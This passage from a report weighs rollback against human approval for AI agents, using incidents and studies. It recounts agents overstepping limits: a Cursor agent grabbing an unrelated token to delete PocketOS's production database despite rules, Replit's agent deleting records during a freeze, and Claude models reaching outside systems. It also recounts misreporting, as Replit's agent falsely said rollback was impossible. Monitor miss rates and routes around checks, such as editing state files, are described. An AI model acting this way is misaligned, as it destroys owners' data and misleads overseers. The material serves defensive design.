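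For payments, part of the fix is to have ordinary software build the label from the invoice number, so the model doesn't have to invent one. If a restored agent pays the same invoice again, it sends the same label, and the bank recognizes it. Zheng and colleagues propose a more general fix, a log of irreversible calls that survives the restore. A second model would compare each new call with the log. If the new call had the same purpose as an old one, the software would return the old result without running the new call. If the recipient had changed, the software would block the call until someone explicitly started a separate branch of work. They haven't yet built this system, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call or that an attacker could fool it.

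Restoring an agent's state can also revive an approval that it has already used, so careless rollback can weaken the approval gates around it.

Duplicates add to the cost of each reversal, which was $200 in the earlier example. If Bob keeps the extra $500, the reversal costs $700. That is still worth paying to undo a mistake that would have cost $10,000, but if the mistake would have cost $600, the company would do better to leave it alone or repair it by hand.

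### Holding the effect back

Rollback can't undo a sent email, but a company can delay the sending. The simplest way is to have the agent write drafts and let a person send them. A draft in a private folder has no effect on anyone outside the system, and deleting it restores the earlier state. The person who sends it also sees the finished text and can correct it.

A folder of drafts is still an approval gate, because pressing "Send" is an approval. It is more convenient than separate prompts, since a person can deal with twenty drafts in one sitting instead of being interrupted twenty times. But the fatigue that makes people miss more problems in permission prompts would presumably also affect them when they review a long queue of drafts.

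Delayed sending looks more like recovery because the software holds each message for a set time, such as ten minutes, and sends it only if nobody cancels. Rollback works perfectly during that time. But delayed sending does not satisfy the output commit rule, because the software releases the message when the time runs out, whether or not anyone is sure about it.

Anyone who cancels a message has to judge it before it leaves. A delay with a veto is therefore a review before the effect, with consent as the default. It can save a great deal of reviewing time, but only because people skip most of the reviews. Suppose someone looks at a random share a of the held messages. The delay then stops a share ad of the mistakes and costs ah in reviewing time, so its value per message is

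a(pdL − h)

less whatever the waiting costs. This is simply the value of an approval gate multiplied by the share of messages that anyone looks at.

The table applies this to an email that nobody can recall, with the earlier 1% error rate, $10,000 loss and $1 review. In the last row, an automated check alerts a person to one message in ten, and those messages contain half of all the mistakes. Both shares are illustrative, and the values exclude the cost of waiting and of the check.

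| Safeguard | Value if reviewer catches 13.6% | Value if reviewer catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every email | $12.60 | $89.00 |
| Delay; a person looks at one in ten at random | $1.26 | $8.90 |
| Delay; a check picks the one in ten to look at | $6.70 | $44.90 |

A good alert, which is itself an automated check before the action, makes a delay about five times as valuable. Without an alert, the delay mostly helps when someone notices a mistake almost at once, such as a wrong address or a missing attachment, which is unlikely when an agent writes the message unattended. A ten-minute delay on the Philadelphia tip would have ended at 11:37 p.m., more than ten weeks before Anthropic found the tip.

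Delays also do more harm in some jobs than in others. A monthly invoice can wait an hour. But an agent that arranges a delivery by chat needs a reply before it can continue, and holding each message for ten minutes would make it useless.

### Limiting the loss

A spending limit works differently, because it caps the loss from a mistaken payment. If an agent can spend no more than $100 on an order, and the order has no other consequences, then L is at most $100. At a 1% error rate, even the reviewer who catches 90% of mistakes saves at most 90 cents per order on average, which is less than the $1 cost of the review. The company can reasonably drop the approval gate for such orders because of the limit, not because of rollback. A mistaken payment is still lost unless the recipient returns it.

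A limit of $500 per payment would have let both payments to Bob through, whereas a limit of $500 per day would have stopped the second. The running daily total also has to be stored outside the agent's saved state, or a restore could reset it.

Limits work well for money because it comes in amounts, but disclosure is much harder to cap. An agent limited to one email a day can attach the whole customer list, and a limit on attachment size won't stop it from sending a single password.

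Isolating an agent from the network is the strictest form of the damage confinement that Patil and colleagues proposed for GoEx. An isolated agent can't email a stranger, pay a supplier or submit a police tip. Isolation works well for tasks such as testing code, but it rules out every job whose purpose is an external effect. For example, a customer-service agent that can't contact customers can only write drafts.

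After the October disclosures, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, urged companies to treat a model as a potential security threat and contain it from the start, according to Entrepreneur. He also wanted an authorized person to be able to stop a model mid-task. Stopping an agent can prevent further external effects, but it doesn't undo those that have already happened.

Isolation can also fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. In each case, the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic's first search missed one incident from January 2026, which the company found by scanning more transcripts that it came across in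 August. Search Engine Journal describes a smaller failure of the same type, in which an unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident.

People who believe an agent is isolated have little reason to watch for effects outside its environment. If the isolation fails, the damage may therefore continue longer than it would with an agent known to be online, and there is no snapshot of the other organization's systems to restore.

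### What remains for human approval

The designers of recovery systems accept much of this objection. *Parallax* makes reversible execution one of its four principles and holds that no action within the system's own domain is truly irreversible. It also argues that constant human oversight defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent. Yet it recommends a fixed policy of human approval for irreversible actions that affect outside systems, such as sending emails and publishing messages.

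That concession is notable because the design's automated checks blocked 98.9% of 280 simulated attacks in the paper's tests without blocking any legitimate action. But the tests were about attacks, and nobody attacked Claude before it wrote to the Philadelphia police. The design also labels sensitive data when an agent reads it, so that a check can block a later message containing that data even if the agent has copied it through several files. These labels could prevent many disclosures, but they would not have stopped the tip, which revealed no secret and could cause harm because it was false.

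Unlike delayed sending, Parallax also treats silence as a refusal. It sends an approval request to all of the user's connected channels at once, acts on the first answer, and refuses the action if nobody answers within five minutes. An agent working overnight therefore can't complete any external action that needs approval until someone wakes up, even when the action is correct and urgent. This matters little for a monthly invoice. But if the same rule had covered the Philadelphia form, the request would probably have expired unanswered at 11:32 p.m., and the police would have received nothing.

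## Noticing the mistake in time and undoing it without new damage

When an agent deletes rows from its own company's database, the damage is inside the rollback boundary, but recovery can still fail. Someone has to notice the mistake, a good copy has to survive it, the people making the repair have to know the copy exists, and the restore must not overwrite later work. If each condition is met 95% of the time, independently of the others, recovery succeeds only about 81% of the time. The company in the earlier cost example needed a recovery rate of about 94.5% before it could drop the gate with the weaker reviewer, which would require meeting each condition about 98.6% of the time.

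### Whether agents notice their own mistakes

The agent is present at every step, so it could notice a mistake sooner than anyone else. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) used language models to classify 6,967 mistakes in failed runs of software and computer-use tasks. Agents that noticed a mistake had usually just received an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, they noticed the mistake in about one run in seven. In 84.1% of the failed runs, the last step looked correct on its own, so a person who checked only the end of the run would have seen nothing wrong. The study leaves out runs that succeeded because the agent corrected itself, so the true rate of noticing is probably higher.

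*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can ask for their own rollbacks. Calling the agent's rollback tool only starts a review, in which the same language model, under separate instructions, reads the record of the run and decides whether to continue or go back. To go back, it picks a checkpoint, and the software restores that checkpoint but keeps notes on what went wrong. Reviews can also happen on a fixed schedule or on an adaptive one, with shorter gaps when the run looks doubtful. The table gives results for one model, DeepSeek-V3, on a set of simulated science tasks.

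| When reviews took place | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Never, with no recovery tools | 67.9% |
| Only when the agent asked | 73.4% |
| Only on a fixed schedule | 74.5% |
| Only on an adaptive schedule | 72.3% |
| When the agent asked and on a fixed schedule | 69.0% |
| When the agent asked and on an adaptive schedule | 76.8% |

Agents' own requests were useful, and adding an adaptive schedule helped further. But adding a fixed schedule led to more rollbacks and fewer completed tasks. Going back too early throws away good work, and agents recover from some errors without help. *When to Intervene?* (2026) describes a shopping agent that keeps switching between two product pages although it already knows which product meets the requirements. It may choose the right one a few steps later.

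These reviews mostly check whether an agent is stuck. The reviewing model's instructions tell it to watch for repeated actions, cycles and a lack of new information, and otherwise to let the agent continue. An agent that quickly deletes the wrong table shows none of those signs.

Rewinding helps more when something outside the agent points out the problem. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 50 runs in which an agent had failed the same requirement five times in a row. Letting the agent rewind rescued 30% of them, compared with 8% when it carried on from the same point. After every attempt, a program reported to the agent which requirement it had failed, and the researchers acknowledge that their system depends on such feedback.

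Zhuang and colleagues also compared rewinding with an automated check that reviewed each action before it ran. With GPT-5.4, rewinding raised the share of completed tasks from 62.2% to 87.8%, while agents using the check completed markedly fewer tasks than those with no safeguard. Few studies compare the two approaches directly, but this one measured completed tasks, not harm, so it doesn't show which safeguard would have prevented more damage.

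### A backup that seemed to be gone

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate setup for testing. It ran into a problem with a login credential and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider.

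In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, writes that the agent then looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. The agent sent a single request to Railway's API, through which programs give the service commands, and in nine seconds deleted the volume that held the production database.

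Crane noticed the deletion quickly and contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the 48-hour undo in Railway's dashboard didn't apply to deletions through the API. PocketOS's own backups were no longer visible after the volume was deleted, so Crane restored the newest copy he could find, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

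The missing data still existed. Railway keeps off-site copies in case of hardware failure or natural disaster, whether or not a customer has set up backups. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the API deletion had made the customer's backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. Railway recovered the data on Sunday, apparently from the off-site copies. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that both companies told ABC News the recovery took 30 minutes once the chief executive and Crane were in touch.

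The 30-hour outage that accounts often describe is roughly how long Crane had waited for an answer when he published his post on Saturday. The recent data was missing for about two days, although PocketOS ran on the old copy for part of that time. Even a restore that takes half an hour can come too late to prevent much of the loss, and counting this case simply as a recovery would overstate the recovery rate.

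Railway's support staff may not have known what the company could restore. On April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer deleted the wrong production volume with the same API command and asked whether any snapshot existed (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and didn't mention off-site copies. If Railway had an off-site copy of that volume, the customer may have lost data that the company could have recovered.

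Accounts also differ on whether PocketOS lost data permanently. Crane and Railway say the data is back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) says it was restored "apparently in full". The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* still records "significant data loss", probably reflecting Crane's first post. None of these accounts explains how PocketOS combined the recovered data with bookings that the rental firms had entered over the weekend.

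### What Railway changed

Railway announced in *Changelog #0288* that it had extended delayed deletion to the API, so a volume deleted that way can now be recovered for 48 hours too. It also delayed deletion of the volume's backups and promised to make it clearer how much access each token gives.

The new delay would have made the PocketOS deletion easy to reverse, but it covers only deleted volumes. In *Production Data Loss*, a support thread from May 2026, a customer had replaced a volume and lost all its data (muckenhammer-create, 2026). According to the reply, the 48-hour window applied if the customer had deleted the old volume, but not if they had wiped it. In another support thread, *Volume data loss*, the volume was intact but the database tables were empty. The customer had never set up backups, and Railway's automated reply said there were no snapshots to restore from. The command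 to delete old orders in the earlier example would do this kind of damage, because it removes rows and leaves the volume in place.

Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* calls a backup that nobody has restored "unverified". It recommends regular drills in which staff restore a copy into a scratch database, compare its row count with the live database's, and record how long the restore took and how old the copy was. It also advises keeping copies outside the project. Before PocketOS needed its newest independent copy, a drill like this would probably have revealed how old that copy was.

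### When the agent says recovery is impossible

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with Replit's agent. He had declared a freeze on changes and, by SaaStr's account, repeated it eleven times in capital letters. After some database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that deleted 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin hadn't realized that the preview and live versions of the app shared one database.

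The agent then told Lemkin that rollback didn't work for databases and that it had destroyed every version. He believed it at first but later tried the rollback, and on July 19 he posted that it had worked, according to the AI Incident Database. Replit had already written in its quick-start documentation that a rollback would reverse database changes, according to The Stack. The agent had no access to that documentation, SaaStr reports. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that with what he knows now, he would have challenged the agent's claim.

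The agent's false answer could have done more damage than the deletion. According to Replit's documentation, a rollback discarded everything done after the checkpoint, including the user's own edits. If Lemkin had accepted the answer and kept building for another week, restoring the old records could have erased that week's work.

IT Brew reports that Replit responded by having the agent search the documentation. Replit also began separating development databases from production ones and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation confines the agent, but because of it, today's checkpoint rollback would not restore live records as it did for Lemkin. A user in his position now would have to know about the separate point-in-time restore and use that instead.

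### Written instructions to ask first

Crane and Lemkin had both given their agents written instructions not to do what the agents then did. PocketOS's project rules prohibited destructive commands unless the user explicitly requested them. These instructions were only text for the model to read, and no software held the command until a person approved it. The two incidents are good evidence against relying on instructions, but they don't show that approval gates fail.

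Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. Whether that confirmation would have saved PocketOS depends on what it displayed. The agent's request identified the volume only by a long code, so a person who believed the agent was cleaning up a test system might have approved it. They would have been much less likely to approve it by mistake if the message had read "this volume holds your production database." A token that could only manage domains would have blocked the deletion without anyone having to review it.

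### Restores that erase later work

Even a prompt and exact restore can do new damage. In experiments published in November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi had a program edit a text file, then tried three ways of undoing that edit. In some cases, they added a later edit by someone else before the undo. They tested each situation in the table on four versions of the file.

| Situation | Restore the whole saved file | Restore only if nobody has edited since | Three-way merge |
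|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Later edit in another paragraph | Later work erased | No change; left for a person | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| Later edit on the same line | Later work erased | No change; left for a person | No change; left for a person |

Restoring the whole file erased later work in all eight cases where there was any. A three-way merge avoids this by separating the agent's changes from later ones. Suppose an agent changes a shop's refund period from 30 days to 300, and a colleague then adds a paragraph about shipping. Comparing the saved copy with the agent's version shows the agent's change, and comparing the agent's version with the current file shows the colleague's. Because the changes are in different places, the software can reverse the agent's and keep the colleague's. If the colleague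 had rewritten the refund sentence instead, a person would have to decide what to keep, and the mistake would stay in place until they did.

Waghmare and Sufi found subtler problems in Git. One documented way to undo a commit (a saved set of changes) is a "soft reset" to the commit before it. This worked in ordinary cases. But when the agent had committed in the middle of a merge, the reset restored the files and lost Git's record that a merge was in progress. If a user then committed the files, the history would no longer show that the two lines of work had been merged. In another test, a contributor had added a commit after the agent's. The same undo removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's mistake there, though the contributor's file remained on disk.

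The database tests show why it isn't enough to check that an undo restored the original state. An agent created a table, someone added a row to it, and the undo dropped the table. The database then matched its original state, so the undo would pass a simple comparison even though the new row was gone. A more careful undo first checked whether anyone had used the table and, finding the row, left the table alone. For changes to a single row, the researchers saved the old value and wrote it back only if the row still held the agent's value. This preserved later changes by others, whether to the same row or to different ones.

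Testing two or four versions of a few chosen cases can show that these failures happen, but not how often. *EvoUndo* (2026) ran 300 trials of a related problem, in which agents change their own supporting software and someone later needs to undo one change while keeping those that followed. Restoring a full snapshot never worked. Recovery programs written by a language model succeeded in 81.0% of trials when the later change affected a different part of the software, and 43.7% when it affected the same part.

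These experiments made changes one at a time, but people and agents often work at the same time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a check goes out of date unless the software ties it to the version of the data it examined. Somebody may edit the file after the tool confirms that nobody has edited it but before the tool restores the old copy.

Another way to preserve work done after the mistake is to restore the data into a separate database. Railway's point-in-time recovery does this and leaves the original running, so staff can copy the deleted orders back and keep the new ones. The Replit restore described earlier replaces the live data instead. Restoring to a separate database is safer, but someone has to decide which rows to copy, and that can take much longer than the restore.

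### Rewind, repair and replay

An older design tries to keep work done after a mistake without making people sort through it by hand. *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes an email server built to let administrators undo their own mistakes. A USENIX slide about the same Berkeley project, *Support Operator Trial and Error?*, calls the method's three steps rewind, repair and redo.

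The server records each user's request before the request reaches the system. *Undo for Operators* explains that this record shows what users intended, separate from what the faulty system did with their requests. When something goes wrong, the administrator rewinds all the server's stored data to a point before the mistake and repairs the cause. The server then replays the recorded requests on the repaired system, so mail delivered and folders created since the mistake reappear.

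For the deleted orders, this would mean returning the database to its state at 2:59 p.m., leaving out the agent's deletion, and replaying every order customers placed afterwards. Brown and Patterson report that their server slowed only slightly and that one disk could hold days or weeks of the log. Storage is much cheaper now, so the log should be affordable for many companies.

Replaying is harder when the mistake has affected what people saw. Suppose an agent sets a chair's price at $5 instead of $50, and ten customers buy one before anybody notices. Replaying their orders at the correct price would charge each of them $45 more than they agreed to pay. Brown and Patterson's software tracks such visible inconsistencies and compensates for them, but the shop would still have to decide whether to honor the low price or cancel the orders.

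The method also suits an email server better than a typical agent. An email server handles a limited set of standard requests, which all pass through one place where software can record them. An agent may change a database, a folder and a customer-management service in the same minute, while staff change all three by other routes. Replay would need a complete log for each system and a way to keep the order of events consistent across them.

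### What a late discovery costs

The longer a mistake goes unnoticed, the more later work a restore can erase. In the cost example, reversing a mistake costs $200 and leaving it in place costs $10,000. Suppose also that a restore replaces the whole database, and that re-entering each hour of erased work costs $100. The table shows what an approval gate is worth per action if people still reverse 95% of mistakes, but only after the given delay.

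| Delay before the restore | Cost of each reversal | Gate's value, reviewer catches 13.6% | Gate's value, reviewer catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200 | −$0.06 | $5.21 |
| 1 day | $2,600 | $3.04 | $25.73 |
| 3 days | $7,400 | $9.24 | $66.77 |
| 98 hours or more | $10,000 or more | $12.60 | $89.00 |

After 98 hours, restoring costs as much as the mistake, so the approval gate is worth as much as it would be without rollback. Even a one-day delay makes the weaker reviewer worth paying for again. The table also leaves out harm that builds up before the restore, such as the rental firms' lost Saturday.

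Selective undo avoids having to re-enter later work, but it is still less likely to succeed the longer the mistake goes unnoticed. If there is a 1% chance each hour that someone changes the damaged record, the chance that it is still untouched is 79% after one day, just under half after three days, and 18% after a week. Once the record has been changed, a person would need to sort out the conflict in most cases. The data needed for the repair can also expire. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false police tip, and Replit's default seven-day history would have been useless for a database error that went unnoticed for that long.

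Other decisions may also depend on the mistake. If an agent wrongly records that a supplier has closed, it may send weeks of orders elsewhere before anyone corrects the record. Restoring the record takes a moment, but somebody then has to find every order that relied on the wrong one. That requires a log, made as the agent acts, of which information led to which action. Ding and colleagues found that the vast majority of the long-running agent systems they surveyed had no such log, so staff who discover a bad record can't tell how many decisions they need to repair.

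## Permission rules that ask only when an action cannot be undone

Many developers and researchers now favor selective replacement, a compromise that lets an agent act without review only when the result can be undone. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common version, in which software refuses forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. It sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they would do if wrong.

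The cost formula supports asking only about irreversible actions, because rollback lowers the value of an approval step only where people are likely to reverse the mistake. But a permission rule has to classify each action as reversible or irreversible before it takes effect, often from little more than a tool's name and the text of a command. How much a company gains depends on how many actions are recoverable and how often the rule misclassifies them.

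### How Claude Code sorts actions

Claude Code's auto mode applies this compromise to coding. Anthropic describes three tiers:

- Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and text searches, run at once. So do specific commands that the user has already allowed.
- Edits to files inside the project folder also run at once, because people can review them through version control.
- Everything else goes to an automated check, including shell commands, web requests, outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

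The ability to undo changes replaces prior review only for edits inside the project. The automated check still reviews the remaining actions before they run, targeting those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems.

The check receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because they could lead the check to a bad decision, and withholds the tools' results because they may contain planted instructions. A quick first pass tends to block actions. If it flags an action, a slower second pass reasons about it and makes the final decision. Anthropic measured both stages on an early version.

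| Test | Error | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions at Anthropic | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | Dangerous action missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous action missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second pass removes most of the needless blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

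Anthropic later strengthened the check with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company that attacked it with synthetic examples. The check's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%, though Anthropic warns that this is not an estimate for real use. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But attempts succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even when Claude models ran with permission checks bypassed, so most of that resistance comes from the models themselves.

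Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Under that advice, a person would review a command to delete old orders from a live database, even if the company had good backups.

### When a recoverable edit does outside damage

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, independently tested auto mode on 128 infrastructure tasks. Each task made the user's goal clear but left the target, scope or acceptable risk uncertain. Agents took 253 actions that changed something, including 93 edits inside the project that auto mode's check did not cover.

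Auto mode as a whole missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions. The check missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions that reached it and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones that did. Ji and colleagues chose these tasks to be difficult, and they attribute the gap between their result and Anthropic's 17% to different workloads. They also ran the test in early 2026, before Anthropic's improvements.

A more accurate check wouldn't catch the unseen edits, because the system isn't designed to check them. When the usual command was unavailable, agents often got the same effect by editing a state file, and in cleanup tasks 92.9% of dangerous actions got through. For example, a project file might list the servers a company wants to keep, while other software deletes any server missing from the list. Version control can restore the list after a bad edit, but not the data on a server the software has already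 deleted.

### Running a command before approving it

A shell command's text may reveal very little about its effects. The command `make clean` runs whatever steps a project's Makefile lists under "clean". *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the command deletes temporary files in one project but source code and its history in another.

The Caper system uses a snapshot to give the reviewer better information. It saves the state of the agent's sandbox, runs the command there without network access, and records what happens. A second language model then compares a short report of the effects with the user's request. If it approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why. As in GoEx's database transactions, the changes become permanent only after approval, but a model approves them instead of a person.

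Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 682 tasks from an existing benchmark, SABER, and on 102 tasks of their own in which an ordinary tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each of the 102 also had a harmless version with the same request and command. The table compares three safeguards, all run inside Claude Code. With YoloFS, the agent sees a summary of its changes after each command and can undo them.

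| Safeguard | Harm on SABER | Harm on hidden-damage tasks | Harmless versions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | None; it never blocks |
| Caper | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |

Wu and colleagues designed the hidden-damage tasks to expose effects that a command's text doesn't show, which favors Caper. They also ran auto mode's check on an OpenAI model, so the table doesn't give the error rate of Anthropic's product.

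YoloFS comes closest to relying on recovery alone. On the hidden-damage tasks, the agent undid changes in 66 of 102 runs, and 63 of those ended without harm. It undid nothing in the other 36 runs, and 33 of those ended in harm. Most of the harm therefore came in runs where the agent should have used the undo tool but didn't.

Caper also provides some evidence that results are easier to judge than proposals. The reviewing model blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions when it had to predict a command's effects from the code, but 1.0% when it saw the actual effects. Harm was low with both predictions (3.9%) and observations (7.8%), so the main benefit was fewer needless blocks. Wu and colleagues did not test whether human reviewers would benefit as much.

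Running an allowed command in Caper's sandbox adds only about half a second, while the model's decision typically takes three seconds. But Caper has to block network access during the trial run because it can't undo effects on outside systems. A malicious program could also detect the sandbox and delay its damage until after the trial run.

### Searching for a way back

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) makes an agent's permission depend on whether software can find a way to undo the proposed action. The system is for agents in airline, retail and telecom customer service. For each tool that changes a record, a person writes down which other tool reverses it, under what conditions, and what the reversal loses. Before a tool call runs, POLAR searches these entries for a sequence of steps that would undo it, given the current records.

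Each step in the sequence gets a score between 0 and 1. An exact reversal scores w, a weight for the person's confidence in the entry. A compensating step scores w(1 − l), where l is a weight for what it fails to recover, such as a cancellation fee. An irreversible step scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR refuses the call if that score is below 0.80. With w at 0.95, for example, a compensating step with a loss weight of 0.1 scores 0.855 and passes, while one with a loss weight of 0.3 scores 0.665 and fails.

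Kang and colleagues tested six models in all three settings, and average task scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations. In the airline setting, the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two stronger ones scored lower. In retail, five of the six scored lower, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR blocked that model's attempts to process returns 150 times because it classified a return as having an external side effect.

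A customer who asks to return a lamp wants the agent to cause an external effect. Nobody can simply reverse a return, so the agent has a reason to confirm the request, but it can't do its job if it refuses outright. Kang and colleagues also built a version of POLAR that prompts the user for confirmation, but they withhold its comparative results because their records conflict. The study therefore measures the effects of refusing actions rather than asking for approval.

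It isn't clear that the search for a recovery sequence produced the gains. In a separate test with one model, the full version of POLAR raised the airline score by 0.080, while a reduced version that blocked almost every change raised it by 0.087. Weaker agents may do better when software prevents them from changing much. The scores also measure completed tasks rather than prevented harm, and POLAR never checks that its recovery sequence works.

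The order of an agent's actions can determine whether an irreversible step does any damage. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), a user asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. Leading models cancelled first, then found no suitable seat. Because the user had asked for the cancellation, a check that considered only authorization might have allowed it. Holding the cancellation until the agent had confirmed a seat was available would have kept the original booking.

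### A replay of 2,158 recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi ran the most direct test of whether saved copies reduce the need for approval. They counted how often different permission rules would have stopped the agent in 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet doing office and customer-service tasks. Of these runs, 949 contained a prompt injection.

Waghmare and Sufi's session-aware gate requires approval for the three classes of action that are hardest to reverse. Once the agent has read data, it also needs approval for any call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. Waghmare and Sufi then added saved copies, which let the agent append text to a private file without approval if software had saved the earlier version first. The table compares both versions of the gate with a simpler rule based on whether a call reads or writes.

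| Rule | Approvals in 1,209 ordinary runs | Approvals in 949 runs with prompt injection | Attack actions held for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read/write rule | 1,895 | 744 | 18 of 29 |
| Session-aware gate | 1,904 | 765 | 29 of 29 |
| Session-aware gate with saved copies | 1,903 | 751 | 29 of 29 |

Saved copies removed one approval (about 0.05%) from the ordinary runs and 14 (1.8%) from the runs with prompt injection. The session-aware gate, which sorts actions by reversibility, required slightly more approvals than the read/write rule, but it also held 11 more of the 29 attack actions that the researchers could identify. It held those 11 only because it treated visiting a webpage as a possible leak. An agent can leak private data by putting it in the address it requests.

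The savings were small partly because few actions qualified. Only 15 of the 59 file appends in the runs met the conditions for a private file that software could save and restore. Waghmare and Sufi didn't extend the saved copies to databases, where a company might be able to restore a customer's old address just as well. The gate also already exempted everything classed as restorable, so the comparison measures what saved copies add to an existing rule.

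The approvals were also simulated, so nobody accepted or refused anything, and the count continued even where a real refusal would have changed the rest of the run. The only model tested dates from early 2025, and newer agents may use tools differently. Even so, the result makes sense for an agent that mostly sends messages and changes bookings, because restoring a file snapshot would undo very little of that work.

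### Why coding may be different

Coding agents often change files that nobody else has seen. In Ji and colleagues' tests, edits inside the project made up 36.8% of all actions that changed something. Exempting those edits from a rule that required approval for every change would have removed more than a third of the requests.

That figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% in the replay, which measured the effect of adding to a gate that already exempted some actions. Ji and colleagues' tasks were also unusual, and some of the exempted edits were dangerous. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the replay's result shouldn't be applied to programming. Caper could extend the savings to many shell commands, which file checkpoints often don't cover.

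A better estimate of the share of approvals that rollback could remove would require a large sample of ordinary coding sessions. For each action that needed approval, researchers would record whether a tested snapshot covered all its effects and whether anyone outside had seen or acted on the change before a restore was possible. Anthropic and OpenAI could start such a count from their session logs, but neither appears to have published one.

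Removing approvals for actions that can be undone might still be unsafe, because people could fail to notice the agent's mistakes. To find out, a company could randomly assign some sessions to a rule that requires approval only for actions that cannot be undone, and keep its usual approvals in the others. It would then compare the losses that remained after recovery, including staff time and any later work erased by the rollback.

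### When the agent reverses correct work

Agents sometimes do damage by trying to fix work that was already correct. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave agents finished work and then falsely blamed it for a later problem. In one task, a manager blames a website's security certificate for a connection error. No replacement certificate is available, but some agents delete the approved one, and every secure connection to the site fails. In other tasks, the damaging step is a rollback to an older version.

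The researchers tested three safeguards with two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, in four agent programs.

| Safeguard | Runs that damaged correct work |
|---|---|
| None | 41.9% |
| A written rule to present new evidence before reversing verified work | 13.2% |
| A gate that holds destructive calls until the agent cites such evidence or a user confirms again | 11.9% |
| The same gate, active only when the transcript shows warning signs | 10.8% |

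The gate on destructive calls cut the share of damaging runs by about 72%. The written rule reduced it almost as much without pausing any calls, although the agents at PocketOS and Replit had ignored similar instructions. The gate let the agent proceed without human approval if the agent cited evidence, so the study doesn't show how much human approval would have contributed.

Every accusation in these tests was false, so a gate that refused all changes would have scored perfectly. The study therefore can't show how often a gate would delay a necessary repair. It also didn't test recovery after the damage. In the certificate example, someone could have restored the setting from the project's history, but visitors would already have failed to connect.

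### Labels that leave out reversibility

A permission rule based on reversibility requires knowing which actions can be undone, and the standard labels don't include that information. Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool's developer can mark it as read-only, destructive or able to reach outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi point out that these labels don't name the action that would reverse the tool's effect, who is authorized to take it, how long it remains possible or what it costs. The protocol also warns against relying on labels from an untrusted source.

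Waghmare and Sufi converted the developers' labels for 481 tools into their own five classes and compared them with the draft labels in their registry. The two sets differed on 118 tools, and for 61 of those the difference changed whether the agent would need approval. Under the developers' labels, 20 tools would skip approval that the registry required, and 41 would need approval that the registry did not require. Ten tools that the developers marked as read-only were listed as irreversible in the registry. Because a reviewer later changed about half the draft labels he rated, these figures measure disagreement and not the error rate of either set.

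With the figures from the earlier cost example, labeling an irreversible action as reversible costs far more than the opposite mistake. Wrongly waiving approval for an email that nobody can recall gives up $12.60 or $89.00 of value, depending on the reviewer. Wrongly requiring approval for an action that people can reverse 95% of the time loses $0.06 with the weaker reviewer, and the better reviewer still saves more than the review costs. It is therefore reasonable to treat an action as irreversible when its reversibility is uncertain, although doing so hundreds of times a day would add to approval fatigue.

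### Steps that add up to a disclosure

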